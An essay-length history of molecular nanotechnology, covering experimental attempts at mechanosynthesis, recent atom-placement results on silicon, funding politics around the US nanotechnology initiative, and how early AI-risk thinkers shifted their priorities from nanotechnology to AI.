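Freitas and Merkle spent much of the 2000s trying to supply the missing chemistry. They led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to build a factory that might fit on a desk and turn natural gas, propane or acetylene into diamond-like products. The best account of what became of it is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist. It examines how far anyone had got with the technology behind "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for replicating machines that a hostile AI might build. The collaborators had planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to assemble complicated structures, and run many tools in parallel, all by 2023, with commercial factories following by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every item on their publication list was theoretical or computational.

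In one of those papers, a simulated tool had to set a pair of carbon atoms down on a diamond surface and withdraw without them. The carbon bonded readily to the diamond, which lowered the energy of the system by about 3 electronvolts (the usual unit for the energy of single bonds). Pulling the tool off took about 5 electronvolts. An experimenter can supply that energy by pulling, but the pull can also tear the carbon off the diamond, which takes less energy. The simulated tool left its carbon behind in one attempt out of five with germanium atoms at its tip, and in none with silicon atoms.

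Smalley had predicted trouble of this kind. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also showed that two tools would fuse if they met tip to tip, and that a tool that touched another's side would tear off hydrogen atoms and become useless.

Only one experimental team joined the collaboration, and its leader had started out as a critic. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, argued in 2004 that even the most basic reaction in the proposals was "practically near-impossible". He asked, for example, how anyone would use one tool to find another. In his own work, he used the tip of a microscope to push buckminsterfullerene, the molecule Smalley had helped discover, around on silicon. He had lost count of the experiments that failed because the molecule stuck permanently to the tip.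 But he approved of Freitas's attempt to work the problem through, and their correspondence led him to try it.

The project began in 2008 and aimed to place carbon on diamond by mechanical force. Moriarty's team first needed to see the diamond's atoms with an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between a fine tip and the surface below. After ten months they had a few poorly resolved images, and they never got as far as placing carbon.

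In an explanation published by titotal, Moriarty attributes the difficulty to the microscope tip and the diamond surface. A tip works only while the atoms at its end are arranged correctly, and ordinary use keeps destroying that arrangement. On silicon, the experimenter can quickly repair the tip by applying a voltage pulse or pushing it into the surface, so that it picks up silicon atoms. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to repeatedly move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also take a lot of preparation, whereas silicon forms wide, atomically flat terraces as it cools after being heated to about 1,200 °C with an electric current. When a commenter on Bouchard's post asked whether better microscopes had since solved the problem, titotal put the question to Moriarty and concluded from the reply that the obstacle had been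 diamond itself, more than microscopes in general.

After about a year the team switched to silicon and got much better results. They used the force of the tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch on the surface, which is a form of mechanosynthesis but far from building anything.

The team never reached the reaction, so the experiment did not test whether the carbon would have stayed on the diamond. People sometimes treat the episode as proof that molecular nanotechnology is physically unworkable, but it does not show that. It did show that the first and supposedly easiest step of a plan to reach factories by 2030 could take most of a year of skilled work and yield almost nothing. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. In 2023, titotal judged the research "fairly dead" but allowed that a new technique might revive it.

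### Carbon on silicon

A new technique for silicon came in December 2025 from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle are among the technique's inventors. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) starts from a version of Moriarty's problem. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally holds a sharp metal needle just above a surface and measures the current that leaks across the gap, and the operator rarely knows how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged.

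They solved this by swapping the two sides. The moving part is a silicon chip with a flat terrace tens of nanometres across, and the sharp points are molecules that stand upright on the opposite surface. Because chemists synthesise these molecules to a single design, every correctly mounted one has the same known tip. When one is used up, the operator moves to the next. The chip's surface also wears out, but the operator can restore it at least a dozen times by heating it to 1,200 °C, the same treatment that makes silicon convenient to use.

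Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage like the smallest unit of diamond, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. A voltage knocks the iodine off and leaves a very reactive carbon end. The operator lines this end up with one chosen hydrogen atom on the chip, turns the voltage down to zero and brings the two sides together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. While the gap is wide, the hydrogen faces an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to reaching the carbon. The barrier shrinks to nothing as the gap narrows, so the hydrogen moves across even in extreme cold. The mechanical motion replaces the heat that gets molecules over such barriers in ordinary chemistry.

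In May 2026 the group added atoms as well as removing them (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They first stripped hydrogen from two neighbouring places on the chip to make a landing site. The molecule's head, a pair of carbon atoms, bonded to the silicon on contact. When the molecule withdrew, the bond between the head and a germanium atom in the cage broke, leaving the carbon pair behind. The group drew an X with nine such pairs. They also bonded new pairs to ones already in place, carbon to carbon, to make chains of four atoms.

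*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports using the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The group then replaced the germanium with carbon to make the head harder to detach, and shortened the legs. The redesigned tool pulled out a silicon atom on every attempt.

| Operation | Surface | Successes | Source |
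|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-capped silicon | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Hydrogen-capped silicon | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | Hydrogen-capped silicon | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | Hydrogen-capped silicon | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | Hydrogen-capped silicon | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
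| Place a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom with the redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

These numbers give Smalley's critics considerable support. One tool with one reactive end is enough to control a reaction, and a tool can release carbon at a chosen spot. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary for people interested in cryonics, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have proved to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these systems. Its readers have a strong interest in molecular repair, since cryonics preserves the dead at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. The conclusion is right for the reactions in the table. But the result on bare silicon is also roughly what Smalley predicted. The molecule's two competing bonds differ in strength by less than one per cent, and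 pushing the two sides together gave the unintended product nearly half the time. His claim that few reactions will suit the method is still open, since the group has so far moved only hydrogen, silicon and pairs of carbon atoms.

The yields are excellent for chemistry but very low for manufacturing. If the four steps that build two neighbouring chains succeed independently at the rates in the table, the whole sequence succeeds about 70% of the time, and the product contains eight carbon atoms. At 95% per step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed about once in 170 tries. Even with 163 successes in 163 tries, the true failure rate could be around 2%. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for his self-copying assembler. If each atom took one operation, and one operation in a billion failed, only about 37% of the copies would be free of errors.

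Error correction could change this calculation, and Blue and colleagues have begun doing it. In one case they noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it with another tool. But each tool molecule must be replaced after one use, and a person has to check the images between steps. Automation may come from other research. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules to build materials.

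Jones's objections have hardly been tested. The carbon work took place in a very high vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where a part of a given stiffness jitters about a ninth as much as at room temperature. Some of the silicon removal took place at 77 degrees above absolute zero, which is a slightly more informative test because the jitter is about half as large as at room temperature. Nobody has yet used the method to make a moving part. All of the results come from one company, which has applied for patents and treats the data behind the June paper as proprietary. No outside laboratory has repeated the results yet.

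The advance also came from an unexpected direction. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone had all told Open Philanthropy that they expected more from soft biological materials than from moving atoms with microscopes. Moriarty, who had spent the ten months working with diamond, was the one who favoured the microscopes.

### From "not built" to "not buildable"

Joy estimated in 2000 that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely by 2020. It didn't come, which should lower anyone's confidence that assemblers are possible, though by less than one might think. Suppose, for illustration, that someone in 2000 gave assemblers an 80% chance of being possible, and a 70% chance of existing by 2020 if they were. That leaves a 24% chance that they are possible but not built by 2020, and a 20% chance that they are impossible. If none exist by 2020, the probability that they are possible falls to 24/(24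 + 20), or about 55%.

That calculation assumes a serious attempt, and the two sides disagree about whether there was one. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy in 2014 and 2015 that dangerous forms of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met. If hardly anyone was trying, the absence of assemblers is weak evidence that the chemistry is unworkable. Jones disagreed that nobody was trying. He argued that much ordinary experimental work at the nanometre scale bore directly on the designs in *Nanosystems*, whatever it was called, and that progress was slow mainly because the science was hard. The diamond episode supports Jones's view that the work was difficult, but also Drexler's view that little effort was made, since a project meant to transform manufacturing had one experimental team.

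Defenders of the idea have always been able to point to living cells, which show that physics allows machines of this general kind. Marblestone called biology a proof of concept for capabilities that are roughly, but not completely, analogous, so the strength of the argument depends on how close the analogy is. Drexler's factories were supposed to be faster than cells, work without water and make materials that no organism makes, and cells are not evidence that any of this is possible.

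*grey goo is unlikely*, an online post, uses the same point to argue against replicators. It defines nanobots as machines that differ from all life in some basic way that makes them superior, then examines the proposed differences one by one. A machine that melts its materials, as most 3D printers do, would fail because large temperature differences can't persist over such short distances. A machine that needs rare elements would run short of them outside a controlled environment, much as algae and bacteria often run short of iron. This argument can't rule out a design that nobody has thought of yet. Still, each departure from biology needs its own evidence, and the closer a design stays to biology, the more its danger resembles that of an engineered germ.

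The record supports "very hard and not soon" much better than "impossible", and "not soon" is enough reason to give a danger lower priority. It is less certain that this is why people's priorities changed, because the dates fit poorly. Smalley's articles, the Royal Society's dismissal and the National Academies' review all came out before the Oxford conference of July 2008, where participants still ranked nanotechnology weapons level with AI as an extinction risk. The failure with diamond came later but attracted so little notice that titotal had to write to Moriarty in 2023 to find out what had happened. The remaining explanation is that years passed with little progress. That could well account for the decline between 2015 and 2020, but it doesn't explain well why LessWrong readers were already much more worried about AI in 2012, eight years before Joy's deadline.

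## The view that scientific politics and money stopped it

Drexler and Phoenix thought progress had been slow because hardly anyone had tried. Some of their sympathisers go further and say that other scientists prevented the work. They say the American government offered a great deal of money for nanotechnology from 2000 onwards, and chemists and materials scientists secured it by taking over the name and discrediting Drexler.

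Parts of this view are well documented. Drexler's programme lost its place in the field he had made famous, and one lobbyist openly explained how. It is much less clear that the research would have succeeded if it had been treated better.

### Whose word it was

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nano-technology" in 1974 for very precise ways of processing semiconductors. Drexler arrived at the word independently in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s people used it for both Taniguchi's kind of work and Drexler's. In a master's thesis, *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, Smith (1998) called the whole field "molecular nanotechnology" and put worldwide spending on it at over a billion dollars a year, though most of the researchers were working on small problems within their own disciplines. Smith thanked Richard Smalley, Ralph Merkle and Christine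 Peterson as leaders of the field. Smalley and Merkle already disagreed about whether anyone would ever build a self-assembler, but Smalley had once described himself as a fan of Drexler's.

This vagueness let Drexler's supporters count ordinary chemistry as progress towards assemblers, and let chemists present their work as part of something revolutionary.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative then tied federal funding to the word "nanotechnology". Lane and Kalil (2005), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, described how they had promoted it inside the Clinton White House. Officials from several agencies had been meeting since 1996, and formal planning began in autumn 1998. Clinton announced the initiative at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000 and asked Congress to raise spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million. Congress provided $422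 million. In his speech, Clinton quoted the 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one as they liked. Drexler traced his own proposal to the same lecture.

The plans were more conventional than the speech. Lane and Kalil had argued that the initiative would revive the physical sciences, because it built on condensed-matter physics, materials science, chemistry and engineering. They also wanted goals that the public could grasp, such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, which did not require an assembler. Officials had designed the programme for the established disciplines from the start, so those disciplines did not capture something meant for Drexler. But officials had sold it partly with the excitement that Feynman and Drexler had created.

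Drexler (2004) made a similar complaint in *Nanotechnology*. He argued that a definition covering any technology with nanoscale features had let specialists attach Feynman's prestige to unrelated research, and that the resulting coalition distrusted the original idea. In Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised*, a supporter of Drexler's quoted a critic named Johnson, who thought that if materials scientists had called their work something else, the money for national nanotechnology programmes might not exist, or might be going elsewhere. The supporter rightly took this as a concession. By the time Drexler spoke to Open Philanthropy (2015), he accepted that "nanotechnology" often referred to materials science with little connection to his proposal.

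### The study that Congress changed

The initiative was already three years old when President George W. Bush signed the 2003 law that gave it a statutory basis. It was paying for chemistry and materials science before Congress wrote the clause that Drexler's supporters most resent. Some later accounts, including Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017), mistakenly credit Bush with creating the initiative in 2003.

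By June 2003, according to *Support for Nanobots Shrinking* (2003), governments, universities and businesses had bet enormous sums on nanotechnology but had placed "no sizable bet" on Drexler's version. Kevin Ausman, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Smalley's university, said nobody was working on it experimentally or had even the beginning of a coherent plan.

The House of Representatives had passed its bill the month before, authorising $2.4 billion over three years, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). The House bill provided for studies of nanotechnology manufacturing and of "safe nanotechnology", while AIP noted that the Senate bill would establish two centres instead. James Pethokoukis of *US News* found that the original House text unmistakably described Drexler's molecular manufacturing and used the term "self-replication".

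The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which Bush signed on 3 December, replaced that study with one on whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Chemists already knew that molecules could self-assemble, arranging themselves as they bump into one another, as soap molecules do when they form a film.

Pethokoukis asked Mark Modzelewski about the change. Modzelewski's trade group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had been a big backer of the bill. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reports his answer. He agreed that self-assembly was known to be possible and said the study would look at how far it could go. He said some aspects of molecular manufacturing might come up, "but knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it". He added that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's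 futuristic sci-fi notions".

This is the best single piece of evidence for the political explanation, because it comes from someone on the winning side. Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) urged readers to write to their representatives in protest. Despite the new wording, the National Academies' committee still considered Drexler's proposal in its study, and in 2006 it recommended experiments.

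The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, later reported that none of the initiative's research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to those experiments. This weakens the official position more than the wording of the Act does. Lane and Kalil put the initiative's budget at over $1 billion a year by 2005. One per cent of that would have been over $10 million, a large sum for a field that later had only one experimental team.

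The amounts in the 2003 Act add up to about $3.7 billion for 2005 to 2008. These were authorisations, which permit spending without providing any money, so Congress did not divert a huge new sum that year. Lane and Kalil thought the Act's main practical effect so far had been more reviews and reports. Muehlhauser quotes the journalist Ed Regis, who wrote that most of the money went to new materials with properties such as toughness and flame resistance, but in the Act that wording describes the work of a single centre.

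### Grey goo as a liability

Although Congress had dropped the study of whether anyone could build self-replicating machines, in the same Act it asked the National Academies whether the country needed standards or strategies for such machines and for their release into natural environments. It also listed AI that "exceeds human capacity" among the social concerns for the programme to consider. SpaceNews reported that Representative Brad Sherman had amended the House bill to cover the possible development of "non-human intelligence".

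The budget's defenders had reason to be nervous about those machines. Joy's essay came out in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, less than three months after Clinton's speech. Lane and Kalil remembered very little opposition to the initiative, and Joy was the only opponent they named. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a swarm of intelligent nanorobots that turns on its makers, brought the idea to a much larger audience. Meanwhile, science managers were predicting a trillion-dollar market for nanotechnology products by 2015.

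When asked about grey goo, a research manager could fund work on making assemblers safe, but that meant conceding that they might be possible. It was easier to say they were impossible, which addressed the public's fear and also removed a competitor for grants.

Drexler thought that this had happened, and listed fear of public concern about the dangers among the coalition's motives. Smalley also believed that talk of these dangers threatened support for the field. According to Regis, he accused Drexler in their December 2003 exchange of terrorising the world with the prospect of grey goo. This does not show that Smalley's chemical objections were insincere, since a scientist can sincerely believe that a machine is impossible and also be glad of it. Most of the testimony about motives comes from Drexler and his allies, and nobody seems to have produced a funding decision in which an official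 cited grey goo as the reason.

If they are right, the warnings about nanotechnology helped make the research unfundable, and so helped prevent what they warned about. The lack of progress would then be poor evidence that the warnings were foolish. Preventing the technology would also be an odd outcome for the Foresight Institute, whose members had always wanted it.

### The comparison with cryonics

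Muehlhauser reached a milder version of the political explanation by studying how new fields grow. He wanted lessons for research on the risks of advanced AI, then a very small field, and chose his cases partly because they resembled it. He used molecular nanotechnology and cryonics as examples of failure. By his count, only about 250 people had been cryopreserved since the 1960s.

He thought both fields had got into trouble in much the same way. Their early advocates wrote for the general public before doing much technical work. Press interest annoyed scientists in the nearest established field, chemistry in one case and cryobiology (the study of life at low temperatures) in the other. The scientists saw something with no compelling evidence getting more attention than their own research, and some wrongly assumed it was also well funded.

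The advocates made this worse by writing dismissively about the established fields, where they were most likely to find recruits and grants. Scientists in those fields then kept them out, an example of what sociologists call "boundary work", in which members of a profession decide who doesn't belong.

The first step fits Drexler's career reasonably well. He published a technical paper in 1981, but *Engines of Creation* reached the public six years before *Nanosystems* gave chemists a detailed design to criticise.

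The evidence of exclusion is much stronger for cryonics than for nanotechnology. By one account, which Muehlhauser notes comes from a cryonicist, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to block cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged California's funeral regulators to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down. Muehlhauser describes nothing so organised against nanotechnology. His main example is that the national initiative largely left Drexler out. Readers who consider the two cases together may overestimate what the chemists did.

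Muehlhauser wrote that the doubtful feasibility of both ideas might entirely explain their slow growth, and that he was very uncertain whether the other factors had made much difference. His comparison of two failures with similar histories could not show that those histories caused the failures, since people in other fields may have behaved just as badly and still succeeded.

### Hall's charge against public funding

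J. Storrs Hall, the former Foresight president, has no such doubts and blames public funding itself in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* According to an anonymous reader's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Hall argues that Clinton's $500 million (which the reviewer misdates to 1990) set off an academic civil war. On this account, materials scientists renamed their work "nanotechnology", ruined the original programme's reputation to secure the grants, and took all the money.

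Hall's explanation is plausible. When a few committees distribute most of the money, scientists may find it easier to win funding by persuading a committee that a rival is foolish than by getting better results. Sivers's reading notes, *Where Is My Flying Car?*, record Hall's view that central funding helps "cadres, cliques, and the politically skilled" take control of a field and resist outside ideas. A writer for the Foresight Institute added that scientists were also competing for the best graduate students, and that *Engines of Creation* had attracted many of them.

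But a programme like Drexler's could have failed to win funding without any plot against it. Lane and Kalil reported that the National Science Foundation had received 48 proposals in its latest competition for nanotechnology centres and could fund six. They also repeated a scientists' joke that "you have to do the experiment before you can write the ...". Drexler's followers had calculations and almost no experiments, so reviewers who had never heard of grey goo and bore nobody ill will would probably have turned them down too.

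Hall's more general evidence is weak. He cites a 2005 OECD finding that economic growth had a correlation of 0.26 with private research spending and −0.37 with government research spending. These correlations don't establish that government spending slowed growth, and they have no bearing on what happened to nanotechnology. Hall also took part in the dispute, and he likewise blames regulators for stalling flying cars and nuclear power. The reviewer liked the book but thought its political analysis was the weakest part.

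### Why nobody else built it

Richard Jones, the physicist who wrote the book *Soft Machines*, disputes the political explanation in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, an essay from about 2025. He accepts that the American debate was bad-tempered and needlessly personal, but argues that science is too decentralised for a few eminent people to suppress a good idea, and that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a career. He also calls the explanation parochial, because American quarrels did not constrain researchers abroad, where the argument was much less heated and many experimenters found Drexler's ideas exciting. He asks why China hasn't developed molecular nanotechnology if it is easy.

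Jones answers that the theorists underestimated the practical problems. He listed six in 2005, and twenty years later he didn't think researchers had made much progress on these or other obstacles.

The point about other countries is strong, but they were less independent of US policy than Jones implies. Lane and Kalil credited Clinton's speech with encouraging foreign governments to invest in nanotechnology, and those governments may also have copied the American definition of it. A young chemist who hoped to prove Smalley wrong also needed a very good microscope and several years of funding.

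Some of that money did exist. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* pointed out that Philip Moriarty had obtained funding for his experiments in Britain, and that Google and NASA were supporting Singularity University, which taught people about the future nanotechnology was supposed to bring. The article asked why, if backers could be found for the teaching, they could not be found for the experiments. The comparison is a little unfair, because courses are easier to sponsor than laboratory work with uncertain results. Still, the political explanation does not easily account for why wealthy believers, who needed no approval from chemists, did so little to fill the gap.

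The recent results from Ottawa partly support both sides. They suggest that federal agencies were wrong to ignore the committee's advice in 2006. More money in 2003 might have produced these results ten or fifteen years earlier, but a factory would still have been very unlikely.

### Why dismissal did not stop AI

AI survived scorn from established scientists more than once, so such scorn is not enough to end a field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, reviewing the subject for Britain's Science Research Council, found that its results had fallen far short of such promises, and British support shrank to a few universities. Neural networks, the approach behind today's systems, had already met a similar setback. *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky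 and Seymour Papert, proved that the simplest networks could not compute certain functions, and many researchers abandoned the approach for more than a decade. Minsky later took the other side in a dispute of this kind, writing the admiring foreword to *Engines of Creation*.

AI's pioneers had made extravagant public promises, as Drexler later would, and had lost funding as a result. But they already had laboratories and students at major universities. When one approach went out of favour, people working on another kept the field going, and many avoided trouble by calling their work something else, such as machine learning or pattern recognition. Drexler's supporters had an institute outside the universities and a single main proposal. They also could not easily rename their work, because they wanted to reclaim the word "nanotechnology".

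Neural network researchers also had easier access to equipment. They could test unfashionable ideas on ordinary computers, which became cheaper every year because businesses and video game players were buying them. Testing mechanosynthesis required a specialised microscope and usually a grant, which gave sceptical reviewers far more power. In Sivers's notes, Hall advises newcomers to get a copy of *Nanosystems*, a powerful workstation and some simulation software, and to spend ten years learning the subject, as the early machine learning researchers did. However, a speech recognition program does its actual job on a computer, while a simulated mechanosynthesis tool must still be built before it can place any carbon atoms.

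The most important difference is probably that small advances in AI were useful in themselves. A slightly better speech recogniser or chess program was worth having and would attract commercial investment. Their developers did not have to believe in superintelligence, and many thought it was nonsense. In 2005 Lane and Kalil mentioned "superhuman artificial intelligence with its own agenda" in the same sentence as self-replicating assemblers, as scenarios that most scientists rejected. These officials took the two fears about equally seriously. But scientists could reject the idea of superhuman AI and still do research that brought it closer, whereas hardly anyone would spend years learning to place single atoms on diamond unless they thought molecular nanotechnology might work.

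Hostility therefore seems to have done more damage to nanotechnology because the work was expensive to start and of little use until many steps had succeeded. This makes the political explanation hard to separate from the technical one. Politics probably delayed the field by some years and deterred most of its potential recruits, and it could do so because the science was hard enough that no early success proved the critics wrong.

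The 2008 Oxford survey suggests that the critics had much less influence on the people who feared nanotechnology. In *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, Yudkowsky wrote that he sympathized with Drexler, and that people could also object to AI, his own field, on the grounds that nobody had ever seen such a thing. Scientific hostility may have eventually reduced the worry by slowing research, but there is little sign that people lowered their risk estimates in response to chemists' objections.

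## The view that argument moved the worriers from nanotechnology to AI

The people who feared nanotechnology paid more attention to one another than to chemists. Between 1999 and 2003 Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argued for putting AI first, while still taking the danger from nanotechnology very seriously. If their arguments persuaded the others, priorities could have changed without a laboratory result in either field.

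These arguments did not begin as warnings about AI, however. In the earliest of them, AI was supposed to save people from nanotechnology.

### The race Yudkowsky wanted AI to win

At the start of 1999, Yudkowsky told the extropian list that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. Another member, Billy Brown, answered that the people at Foresight had thought hard about how to avoid grey goo. On 5 January, in *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) called their "active shields" a pipe dream. He thought such defences might stop a malfunctioning assembler, but that "red goo" built by a military would beat them every time. He also expected deterrence to fail, because a country could develop nanotechnological weapons with less visible preparation than nuclear ones and would gain more by striking first. He wrote that humanity's main hope was a "quick kill via AI".

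By March Yudkowsky had put numbers on this, which a member who signed himself den Otter quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a nanotechnological war to come before an AI that could improve itself past human level. He expected the war before 2015, and his most realistic date for the AI was 2020. His earliest date for the war was 2003, and his most optimistic date for the AI was 2006.

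Den Otter objected that Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong technology. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and argued that nobody could predict or resist a superintelligence, which list members called a "Power". He proposed moving to Mars and delaying any superintelligence until he could become one himself, which made him easy to dismiss. But his comparison of the two dangers did not depend on those proposals, and he made it more than three years before Yudkowsky reached a similar view.

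Yudkowsky replied the same day that a Power might turn out to be benevolent, but goo certainly would not. He concluded that people should create a Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence". This follows only if the alternative is nearly certain death, which he argued by putting the chance of a future with neither goo nor Powers at about zero. His case for building AI quickly thus depended much more on his forecast for nanotechnology than on his beliefs about AI.

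Yudkowsky did not think AI was safe. In October another member, Xiaoguang Li, suggested that a Power would almost certainly find humans insignificant. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know, but would not put the probability below 10% or above 60%. It is unclear whether he meant the probability that humanity would survive or that it would not, but either way he accepted at least a 10% chance of disaster from the project he was promoting.

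He could accept it because he thought nobody could do much about those odds. He wrote that if benevolent Powers were possible, it would be because nothing interfered with their creation, not because people had made a heroic effort. He also thought that neither technology could be suppressed indefinitely, since both would keep getting easier to build until one person could do it. In his view, people could therefore influence only which arrived first.

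### What the Singularity Institute was for

At the beginning of 2000, Yudkowsky turned this reasoning into a programme in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He called AI the best candidate for bringing about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and wrote that "we need to outrace nanotechnology" to avoid losing.

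To work out how fast AI development had to go, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others arrived first and sped it up. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, and adjusted it for later news. He put the chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015 at 65%, with even odds by 2012. After reports of more breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier.

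Some of his other evidence was weak. He noted that *Time* and *Business Week* had covered nanotechnology and that someone had spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms, but neither fact helps much in predicting when anyone will build an assembler.

He expected AI in 2020, about ten years after nanotechnology, and uploading in 2040. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up, but that money and programmers could speed up AI fairly easily, so he set a target of 2010 for AI and preferred 2005.

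Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving before AI. He proposed designing survival stations in space so that part of the species could outlast a nanotechnological war, which he now considered deadlier and far more likely than grey goo. He wanted a "brute-force" AI design ready to run as soon as nanotechnology supplied powerful enough computers.

In March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) told someone who wanted to prevent such a war that the task was hopeless in the long run. He advised delaying the war for a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers and getting those computers to four AI researchers, including himself. He signed the message as a senior associate of the Foresight Institute.

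The plan called for a non-profit organisation that would start with two programmers and need about $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began in July 2000 with start-up money from Brian Atkins.

Fear of nanotechnology accounts for much of Yudkowsky's hurry to build a superintelligence. In the message that den Otter answered, Yudkowsky wrote that from an altruistic point of view he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was rushing because a longer wait gave humanity more time to destroy itself. But he also described the Singularity as a quest that gave the rest of human work its point, so he would probably have wanted to build a superintelligence even in a world without assemblers, though with less reason to do it by 2010.

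The institute was not founded to protect people from AI. In October 2000 it stated on its website that its AI would be friendly to humanity and would probably surpass human intelligence in about 2008 or 2010.

### How AI became the danger

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of several essays he later wrote about his early mistakes, Yudkowsky recalled that until 2000 he had expected any superintelligence to work out what was right and do it. His first doubt was that if life turned out to be meaningless, a superintelligence would find no right answer, but some people, presumably including Atkins, would still prefer that it not kill them. Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for a project that Atkins might have reason to regret, so he began working out how to give an AI a morality as a fallback.

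The result was a design for AI with reliably benevolent goals, which Yudkowsky (2001) described at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The design changed his plans very little at first. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalled treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan and still intending to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. The draft he circulated to the extropian list fits that account. In its table of contents, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (deciding not to develop a technology) and a plus sign beside selective support.

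Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated the full change to late 2002. He asked what his AI proposals from 1997 would have done and concluded that they would have killed everyone. He decided that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. He wrote that he had gone on believing the Singularity itself was invulnerable even after accepting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity.

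These recollections don't quite match his messages from the time. He remembered assuming that AI could not be dangerous, yet in October 1999 he had given substantial odds of disaster. He may have stated the number without taking it seriously, and he describes his attitude in 2001 in similar terms. His view of what determined the odds changed more clearly. In 1999 he thought they were fixed, but by the end of 2002 he thought they depended on how well the programmers understood what they were doing, so he came to see AI as a problem to work on rather than just a gamble.

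He changed his view because he had re-examined an old plan. Nothing in nanotechnology prompted the change, since his middle date of 2010 was still eight years away, and no one had built an AI that frightened him.

Yudkowsky still felt that time was short, but for a different reason. In 2000 his deadline had come from Drexler. In a December 2002 message, quoted by a commenter on the 2008 essay, he explained that he was working on AI and not on enhancing human intelligence because nobody would pay for enhancement and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". Moore's law is the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, and cheaper computing would make it easier to build an AI without understanding it. This one remark is thin evidence that his reason had changed.

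In 1999 Yudkowsky had wanted to beat the builders of assemblers, but by 2008 he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, were arguing about how to deal with careless builders of AI. Legg objected in the comments that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a careful team would probably not be first.

### Bostrom on the order of arrival

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk at some point. If a friendly superintelligence came first, it could help prevent the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then face superintelligence anyway. This argument did not require a date for either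 technology. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom had already said that getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

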